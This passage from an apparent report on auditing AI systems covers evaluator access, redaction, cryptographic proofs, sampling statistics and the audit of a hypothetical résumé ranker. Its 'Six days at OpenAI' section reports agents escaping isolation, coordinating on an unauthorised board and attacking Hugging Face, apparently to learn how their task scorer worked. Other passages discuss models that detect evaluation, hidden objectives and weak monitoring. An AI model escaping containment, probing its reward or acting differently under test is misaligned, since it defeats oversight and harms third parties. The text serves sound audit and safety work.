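The simplest arrangement is a confidentiality agreement. If it covers everything learned in the audit, it protects the company's secrets but also stops the auditor from publishing the verdict. An expert facing a very large penalty for a leak, such as the $1 million in the terms first offered in the Pickett case, may also leave out a true finding that comes close to revealing a secret. A better agreement states that the auditor may always publish the scope of the audit, the access the company gave and refused, and the result. Under American law, no contract can remove a person's right to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law.

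For more sensitive material, companies can use a secure room. The auditor reads code or files on a computer with no internet connection, in the company's office or a lawyer's, and may take away only approved notes. In the remote version, the auditor sends in a program, the company's machines run it on the protected data, and only the results come back. Both versions keep the secret in one place, but they give the company some control over the evidence. The company decides which files are in the room and can watch what the auditor looks for. In the remote version, it may even see each test before it runs. An auditor should therefore hold some tests back until the day of the audit and be free to ask for files that the company didn't offer.

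A company can easily distort an audit through redaction, since deleting a single paragraph can make a critical report look favorable. As a partial remedy, METR now opens its reports with a statement on whether the company removed anything that mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information, includes such a statement. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) read the full text and judged the deletions against four criteria. Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but an outside reviewer had read them and could have objected.

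### Proving a test without showing the model

Suppose the vendor refuses to let the auditor handle the scoring model at all and offers to run the tests itself. It could quietly run them on a better-behaved version. It could also return the model's answer to a different input, a trick that Goyal and colleagues tried to detect in their experiments. Cryptographers have a way to rule out both. The procedure has four steps:

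1. Before the tests, the vendor publishes a commitment to the model, a short string of characters that it calculated from the weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the vendor cannot later find other weights that match it.
2. The auditor chooses the test résumés and sends them to the vendor.
3. The vendor runs the model and returns the scores, together with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that only a correct run of the committed model could practically have produced.
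4. The auditor's computer checks the proof, which takes far less work than making it and discloses nothing else about the model.

Making the proofs is slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that they could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving the scores of 10,000 test résumés one after another would take up to 104 days:

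10,000 × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes ≈ 104 days

A smaller model, more machines or a better method would each shorten the time this takes. Using a special chip that signs a statement of which program it ran takes less computing, but the auditor must then trust the chip's maker and whoever houses the chip.

The proof is also limited because it ties the scores only to the committed model, and an employer may be running a different one. Somebody therefore has to compare the commitment with the copy installed at each of the 400 employers. Such a proof would not have revealed Volkswagen's cheating either, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, and that software recognised when it was being tested. A vendor could give a valid proof for a program that does the same.

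### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Since mid-2026, the largest AI companies have begun letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The terms vary so much that readers learn very little from the phrase "independent evaluation" unless the terms are also given.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. On 15 October, Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal its computing and training methods. It has therefore given a METR team access like an employee's, to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives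 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Both have desks inside the company they examine and daily contact with its staff, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR is there by invitation.

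METR's best-known review of Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared five days after that announcement but did not use the new access. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims of their own was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

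That clearly shows the value of confidential access, since people who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept their conclusions. Still, the public learned about the weakness because Anthropic chose to allow its disclosure.

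In November METR published two documents from a deeper assessment, for which Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and a great deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

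OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. He acknowledged that they may satisfy a weaker promise, made in the White House accord, that companies would work with outside auditors or evaluators.

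| Work in 2026 | What the evaluators could use | What the company could do to the published report |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model by remote connection, with its raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards | Approve it or refuse |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment findings (October) | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic (November) | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information |
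| OpenAI's embedded assessors (from November) | Whatever each agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

The November assessment had the deepest access of the three finished pieces of work and the heaviest redactions. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the more secrets evaluators see, the more a company will want to remove from their report. Deep access therefore makes evaluators better informed but doesn't necessarily give readers more to check, so readers must trust the evaluators more.

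### Six days at OpenAI

The hardest case so far followed an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked.

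OpenAI gave three outside researchers access, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the tests. OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigation excluded everything else, including how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would work.

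OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI itself says that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. So the investigators could reconstruct the attack in detail, but had no mandate to judge whether it was likely to happen again.

The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down and encrypted. They also could not search the company's systems and had to ask for data. For the first visit, planned for two days, they worked from about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set, about 1,300 in total.

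Wijk and colleagues then checked whether the fuller set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From the matches, they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. An auditor of the invented ranker could run the same check by drawing 100 rejection emails at random from an employer's outbox and looking for the matching applicants in the vendor's data.

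Other weaknesses were harder to fix. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose own agents were among those that had used the board. They warned that it made mistakes, some of which they noticed only late. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the public report to thirty verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest and stated that they had mentioned every important redaction.

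The most revealing limit, unrelated to redaction, was that Wijk and colleagues did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. To their credit, they acknowledged that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who depend on companies for future access have a reason to be lenient whatever the contract allows, much as Gujarat's auditors had with the factories that hired them.

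OpenAI had no obvious duty to give outsiders access. Goyal and colleagues note that the breach did not trigger California's reporting requirements, which cover a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The Decoder reported that METR had said a full inquiry, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. METR had also said that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Six days with a thousand transcripts was productive for a first look.

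It was still far from what happens after an air crash. The NTSB chooses its own questions and can compel witnesses and records. The maker's engineers help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the findings. If the findings involve a trade secret, the board may publish it to protect health and safety after giving the company a chance to comment. The company can argue for redaction, but the investigator decides, which is the reverse of the arrangement at OpenAI.

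### Access terms for the résumé ranker

An auditor can test the invented ranker without working at the vendor's office. Requirements A and B in the scope statement concern who gets through and how scores change, so the auditor mostly needs a separate copy of the December release that accepts unlimited test résumés, plus the two employers' real settings and applicant records with the names removed. The vendor's records of its own bias tests can stay in a secure room. The auditor doesn't need the source code at the start, but the contract should let the auditor read it in that room if the results can't otherwise be explained.

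The contract should let the vendor ask the auditor to remove only code, weights, personal data and unfixed security holes from the report. It should require the report to keep the verdict, the figures behind it and any record of refused access. The manager of the audit fund, who already chooses the auditor, could settle disputes about redaction within ten days.

If the vendor rejects these terms, the employers can use the Houston judge's remedy, which is to let the vendor keep its secret but stop using the ranker. One employer among 400 would have little leverage if it threatened this alone, so the employers should agree to act together when they set up the fund, before any of them has a dispute with the vendor.

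## Testing the system: samples, access and reliable evidence

Once the auditor of the invented résumé ranker has a copy of the December release and the two employers' records, testing can start. The auditor chooses an outcome to measure, draws a sample, runs the system, calculates the result with its uncertainty, and looks for causes. The auditor should write these choices down before seeing any results, because someone who wants a particular answer can keep trying comparisons until one gives it. Chance also produces false alarms. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair system, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting bias, at least one will do so 64% of the time:

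1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

### Choosing the outcome

The auditor could measure each applicant's score, whether it is above the cut-off, or whether the employer hires her. Scores give the most detail, but a difference of two points matters mainly near the cut-off. Hiring matters most to applicants, but it also depends on interviews, which the scope statement excludes. Under Requirement A, the auditor therefore counts the qualified applicants who score above the cut-off.

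The usual summary of such counts is the impact ratio, which New York City's hiring law uses to compare groups' selection rates. Suppose that 20% of the men and 15% of the women who apply to the haulage firm get above its cut-off:

0.15/0.20 = 0.75

This is below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths guideline, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting hiring tests that might discriminate. The agencies didn't treat a ratio below 0.80 as proof, and it might not count if it rested on a handful of applicants. A smaller gap could still count against an employer if it was significant both statistically and in practice.

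An employer can also meet the guideline while rejecting one group far more often than another. If an employer selects 98% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.82, but women are rejected ten times as often as men. The auditor should report the ratio, both selection rates and the number of people in each group.

### Drawing the sample and running the system

The auditor needs real applicants to test requirement A, because the result depends on who applies to that employer. Invented résumés work better for requirement B, which limits how much a career break may lower a score. The auditor can write pairs of résumés that differ only in the break, whereas real applicants who took breaks also differ from those who didn't in age, occupation and many other respects.

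The vendor shouldn't choose which real applicants the auditor uses. If it supplied only neatly formatted résumés, the parser would make few mistakes and the auditor would learn little about how it handles messier ones. The auditor should take everyone who applied in a stated period, or draw names at random from the employer's own records. Someone who applied for five vacancies shouldn't count as five people, since the ranker will probably treat all five applications alike. If the employer didn't record applicants' sex, the auditor may have to guess it from first names, and wrong guesses will usually make a real gap between men and women look smaller.

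An auditor with a copy of the software can run last year's résumés through the December release in an afternoon instead of waiting for new applicants, although this year's applicants may differ from last year's.

During the run, the auditor records the version, the settings and every input and output, so that a second auditor can repeat the test. It also helps to send some résumés through several times, because some learned models don't always give the same answer. If a résumé scores 71 on one run and 74 on the next, the auditor can't tell from a single pair whether a career break lowers the score by more than one point, and has to average many runs.

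### How precise the impact ratio is

If the haulage firm's figures come from 200 women and 200 men, 30 women and 40 men got through. Another 400 applicants of the same kind would give somewhat different numbers. To estimate how different, statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, and taking the logarithm makes the likely errors roughly equal in both directions. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the log ratio is:

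√[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

For the haulage firm, this gives:

√(0.85/30 + 0.80/40) ≈ 0.22

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the logarithmic scale. In terms of the ratio itself, that means dividing and multiplying 0.75 by about 1.54, which gives an interval from 0.49 to 1.15. If auditors used this method on many samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true ratio. Larger samples with the same two selection rates give narrower intervals:

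| Applicants in each group | 95% interval for the ratio | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.49 to 1.15 | Women may do far worse than the guideline allows, or slightly better than men |
| 5,000 | 0.69 to 0.82 | Women do worse than men, but the ratio could be on either side of 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 to 0.80 (just under) | The ratio is below 0.80 |

If the measured ratio is 0.75, the auditor needs about 8,900 people in each group before the whole confidence interval lies below 0.80. Few employers get that many applicants for one kind of job in a year.

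If the standard covers only what happened to these 400 people, there is no sampling error, because the auditor has counted all of them. The interval matters when the auditor wants to say how the ranker will treat other applicants. The hospital, with 100 applicants of each sex and a ratio of 0.74, failed requirement A on its past results. As an estimate for future applicants, the same ratio has an interval from 0.64 to 0.84, which is too wide to show whether the hospital would fail again. Requirement A should say whether the auditor is to judge past results or expected future treatment.

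It should also say who gets the benefit of the doubt. If an auditor fails an employer only when the whole interval lies below 0.80, an employer that selects 40 of 200 men would fail only if it selected 19 or fewer of 200 women, less than half as many. If an auditor instead passes an employer only when the whole interval lies at or above 0.80, the same employer would have to select at least 47 women to pass. Selecting 40 women, the same number as men, would not be enough. Small employers would hardly ever fail under the first rule and hardly ever pass under the second. A third verdict, "inconclusive", is more honest, provided nobody presents it as a pass.

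### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some faults are rare but serious when they happen. The ranker might misread the dates on an unusual résumé and reject an excellent nurse. An auditor who finds no failures can use the same 3/n rule that applies to Tesla's Dutch mileage. It comes from setting the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure, when each fails with chance *p*, equal to 5%:

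(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 4,700 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. The trials also have to be independent, so 3,000 near-copies of one résumé would not be enough. A system that passes can still do a good deal of harm when it is used widely. If the 400 employers together receive a million résumés a year, a failure rate just under one in 1,000 means nearly 1,000 mistakes a year.

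The ranker can score 3,000 résumés in minutes, but a person checking whether each score is right would need 250 hours at five minutes a résumé. Paired résumés avoid much of this work, because an auditor can see that a career break changed the score without knowing the correct score.

Testing alone is far less practical for aircraft. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using the example of a system that may fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

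Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing.

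Separate teams can write versions of the same program and use the majority result, in the hope that the versions won't fail together. In a well-known experiment, researchers ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Similarly, when an auditor checks one résumé ranker against another, the two can agree and both be wrong.

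Their argument is weaker for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. They calculate that 16 days would be enough to test a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than normal use.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a software standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed".

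Aviation authorities therefore judge the design and the development process too, since reviewing either may reveal a fault that would appear only once in millions of hours. But this evidence also falls short of proof. Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment can establish which development method produces software this reliable, so engineers have to choose a method partly by reasoning and extrapolation.

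### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Cars present the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If deaths did occur, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The report concludes that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before sale.

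Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven nearly that far. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports about 3 crashes involving death or serious injury, 95% fewer than the 58 or so that human drivers would have had on the same kinds of streets. Waymo could show this partly because it counted serious injuries as well as deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would produce only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

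Small samples within this record still deserve caution. Waymo (2026) noted that its cars had no crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2. But with an average of 1.2, ordinary drivers would also have none about 30% of the time:

e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30

The Atlanta evidence on commoner events is much stronger, with 86% fewer crashes involving any injury.

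Waymo's success doesn't overturn Kalra and Paddock's conclusion, since the evidence came from cars already carrying the public. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* describes itself as the first assessment of such a system to reach statistical conclusions about these more serious crashes, and it needed 56.7 million miles of driving to do so. Someone had to judge the cars on other evidence before they carried their first passengers.

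### Looking for causes in data, code and use

An auditor who finds a gap should look for its cause, if only because the employer needs to know what to repair. At the hospital, the auditor can compare the résumés of the 35 applicants below the cut-off with the data the parser extracted, and will see that the parser left out their part-time years. When the auditor corrects the data and runs the ranker again, all 200 applicants get through, so the parser's error accounts for the whole gap.

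Lowering the hospital's cut-off to four years would have the same effect there, but it would leave the error in place for every other employer, so fixing the parser is better.

A cause in the training data is harder to find. If the vendor trained the model on one firm's past hires, and that firm rarely hired people who had worked part-time, the model may have learned to mark part-time work down. The auditor can detect the effect with paired résumés but needs to know what data the vendor used to explain it. How recruiters use the list can matter too. If they read only the first page, applicants just above the cut-off may do no better than those below it. To check this, the auditor has to watch recruiters or study their records.

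In the hospital's case, the auditor needed to see the parser's output as well as the final list. A learned model may not produce a readable intermediate result like this, and researchers disagree about how much of the model's inner workings an auditor needs to examine.

### Is it enough to test from outside?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access works for any kind of model, gives concrete evidence about the system being audited, and exposes less of the company's proprietary information than deeper access does. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs deeper access.

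*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that black-box tests are often inadequate. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while still relying on biased reasoning, and explanations that auditors infer from outputs alone are often unreliable.

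With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal numbers to search for inputs that make it fail. They can also study which parts of the model produce a behaviour, and train it further to see whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, details of how customers use the system and the company's own test results. This includes the vendor's training data and the recruiters' records, which an auditor could lack even with every weight in the model. Casper and colleagues also describe a way to let auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, which would ease many companies' objections.

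Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. It said there would always be better ways, such as testing inputs and outputs, to verify a system's performance than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Until recently, both sides had little evidence of how much a given increase in access improves an audit.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

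Goyal and colleagues measured this directly in November 2026. They simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks trained to carry out an audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and the probe's size, which was their measure of computing power.

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of intermediate numbers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the score or word probabilities behind the answer, then the internal layers, from the one nearest the output back towards the input.

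| | Measuring a fairness gap | Detecting manipulated answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe had to determine | The difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer returned the model's answer to a different input | Whether a language model's reply was a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
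| Queries the probe could use | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | From 100 up to 3,000 for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| What helped most | More queries and a larger probe | More internal access | The internal layer nearest the output |

The classifiers were simple programs that sorted inputs into two classes. A larger probe reduced the average error on the fairness gap by 0.02 to 0.10. Among probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs has the information needed to estimate it.

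For the other two tasks, the researchers scored each probe by how often it would rate a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Probes that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 at detecting manipulation, regardless of their size or number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains more information about the input. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

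In the lie-detection task, the layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with 100 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly more than the 0.90 for probes with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035. Mistral's model was an exception: its deeper layers kept helping, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers.

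Regulators and auditors can use these results when negotiating access with vendors. If a vendor refuses to show its model's internals, an auditor measuring a fairness gap can ask for more test runs instead and lose little. But if the vendor reveals only yes or no, more test runs aren't enough for an auditor who suspects that the answers aren't genuine. That auditor needs either deeper access or a cryptographic proof that they are.

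The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With the most transcripts and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor who relied on the first figure would be badly overconfident. The training lies in the researchers' dataset came from models instructed to deceive. When models instead lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data or deeper access sometimes made the detectors worse on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the training lies.

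The study has other limits. The small classifiers took only five numbers as input and learned from artificial data, so they were much simpler than a résumé ranker. Goyal and colleagues tested large language models only on lie detection. They trained the probes using known right answers, which a real auditor usually doesn't have. Some of their charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so an auditor should expect less from a single attempt. A better method, though, might get more from the same access. They also didn't test access to weights or training data, which Casper and colleagues consider valuable.

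The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem. Goyal and colleagues found that an auditor can measure a known quantity from outside, which gives Google's position some support. Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with faults nobody has thought to measure and with the reasons for a model's behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. But they also cite research in which lie detectors with internal access did only slightly better than black-box ones.

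The test copy and the employers' records are enough to check requirements A and B for the invented ranker, but an auditor needs more to explain a gap or look for faults that the requirements don't mention. Casper and colleagues also want every audit report to state what access the auditor had and which methods they used, because "we found no bias" means little without that information.

### Checking that the test matches ordinary use

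Black-box test results reflect how a system behaves in practice only if the tested copy is the one in use and behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this match with practice as certain and counts it as an advantage of such tests, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently when they were not being tested. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can improve a system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Goyal and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. A vendor may also send the auditor an old version by mistake.

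Unannounced samples make it harder for a vendor to prepare for a test. The vendor agrees to testing in the contract but doesn't know when it will happen or which résumés the auditor will use. With an employer's permission, the auditor can also submit invented applications through the employer's usual website. The auditor should withdraw them before recruiters spend time on them or a real applicant loses a place.

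Live records let the auditor check that the test copy matches the installed system. Suppose the auditor picks 300 applicants at random from those the hospital ranked with the December release, and runs their résumés through the copy with the same settings. If every score matches, the 3/n rule implies that the copy and the installed system disagree on no more than about 1% of such applicants. The records should come from the hospital's own systems, because a vendor that had changed the copy could also change its own logs.

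The auditor can then compare the test result with field data on what happens to real applicants after the audit. The test might have given men and women equal selection rates, while the ratio of the two rates among the next 5,000 men and 5,000 women is 0.75, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.82. That interval is far enough from 1 to need an explanation. The ranker may have changed, or the new applicants may differ from those in the test.

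For example, outsiders have made such a comparison for driverless cars. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars were involved in crashes 68% less often than human drivers in the same places, and in crashes with injuries 81% less often. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

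Such comparisons need care even when everyone is honest. Waymo points out that companies running driverless cars must report even minor contact, while human drivers don't report many of their crashes to the police. It adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries and for the streets where its cars drive most, and lists the crash reports it used so that others can repeat the work. But federal rules require companies to report their crashes, not their mileage, so the institute had to rely on Waymo for that figure. An auditor of the ranker would be in the same position if an employer reported how many women it rejected, but the auditor had to get the number who applied from the vendor.

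If live records or field data contradict the test results and nobody can explain why, the auditor should withhold a verdict on that deployment, however well the ranker did in the test.

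## Covering many deployments and frequent updates

The scope statement for the hypothetical résumé ranker covers one release at two employers. Within a month the vendor will have replaced that release, and the other 398 employers will still have had no audit. The ranker is hard to cover for three reasons. It has 400 deployments, each with its own settings and applicants. A single design affects about a million applicants a year, so one fault in it can harm many people. And the vendor issues twelve versions a year. Auditors can sample the deployments, and they can examine the design more thoroughly because it affects so many people. They also need a rule about which version changes require a new audit.

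### How many bridges, aircraft designs and algorithms there are

The United States had 624,193 highway bridges in June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highway Bridges* (2026). The Federal Highway Administration's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2024) estimates that states and other owners carry out 342,475 bridge inspections a year, at an average of eight hours each. That is about one inspection per bridge every 22 months, and a good deal of work:

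342,475 × 8 = 2,739,800 hours

Bridge inspection would occupy about 1,500 people full time, assuming each works 1,800 hours a year. The agency made the estimate to measure the burden of its reporting rules, so it is only a rough guide to the labour involved.

Aviation authorities approve far fewer designs. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026) counts 308,793 aircraft under the agency's oversight, but the FAA's *Supporting Statement A* reports only about 739 applications for design approval in the 2019 financial year and 763 in 2020. Those figures include amended and supplemental certificates, so entirely new aircraft types make up only part of the total. The U.S. Code (2019) defines a supplemental type certificate as one for a change to a product that already has a certificate. A single approval can take years. According to EASA's *Consolidated Annual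 Activity Report 2024* (2025), the European agency needed five years to certify the Airbus A321XLR, a long-range version of an existing airliner. For cars, the Dutch authority's 50,000 approvals a year overstate the number of new models, because many cover a single part.

Nobody has a comparable count of decision algorithms. Davis and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that a few suppliers' general-purpose models are built into "millions of downstream systems". That figure gives only an order of magnitude, and many of those systems make no decisions about people. If a million of them needed an eight-hour inspection every two years, the inspections would take 4 million hours a year, about one and a half times what bridges take. A large country could manage that, but it would first need a list of the systems, like the one it keeps of bridges.

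### What a shared design saves

Suppose that an audit of the ranker itself costs $100,000 and an audit of one employer's use of it costs $4,000. Both prices are invented. If each of the 400 employers commissioned both audits separately, they would spend $41.6 million. If they shared one audit of the product, they would spend $1.7 million. With *N* employers, the cost to each is:

$100,000/*N* + $4,000

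With 400 employers, each would pay $250 for the product and $4,000 for the deployment. More customers would lower the first amount but not the second.

Type approval is cheap per vehicle because the second part of the cost, which can't be shared, is so small. The Dutch authority's €365,000 bill for five months' work on Tesla's software comes to about €9 for each of the nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas that can use it. Employers can't share most of the cost of auditing the ranker because of the differences between them.

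Auditors also have fewer tools for that part. Davis and colleagues cite a survey in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system.

Sharing a design also concentrates the harm from its faults. Imagine an applicant who applies to ten employers, each of which has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 10 million:

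0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

If all ten use the same ranker with the same settings, and it has a 20% chance of misreading her résumé, there is a 20% chance that all ten reject her. Real employers fall between these cases, because recruiters share prejudices and employers set different cut-offs. But the example still gives a reason to examine a widely used product more deeply, and the employers can afford to, since doubling the budget for the product audit would cost each of them only $250.

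A fault in a shared design is at least easier to fix once somebody finds it. The FAA issues more than 300 airworthiness directives a year, according to its *Aircraft Certification by the Numbers* (2022). These are orders to fix a safety problem in a product already in use, and they apply to every aircraft that has the problem.

### Auditing a sample of the employers

Suppose that 20 of the 400 employers have misconfigured the ranker. An auditor who draws 55 employers at random has about a 5% chance of missing all 20:

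(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (326/346) ≈ 0.048

The necessary sample hardly grows with the number of deployments. If 5% of 40,000 employers had misconfigured the ranker, a random sample of 59 employers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Finding one misconfigured deployment is much easier than finding all of them. On average, the sample of 55 would include 2.75 of the 20, and the auditor would know nothing about the other 17 or so. To have a 95% chance of catching all 20 by random selection, the auditor would have to examine 399 of the 400 employers. Rare faults are also easy to miss. If only four employers had misconfigured the ranker, a sample of 55 would have a 45% chance of including at least one of them.

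This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every misconfigured deployment they examine. If they overlook three in ten, as bridge inspectors overlook cracks, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 misconfigured deployments falls from 95% to about 87%.

At the invented prices, the main choices compare as follows:

| What the auditor examines | Cost | Faults in the product | The 20 misconfigured employers |
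|---|---|---|---|
| The product only | $100,000 | The auditor may find them | The auditor finds none |
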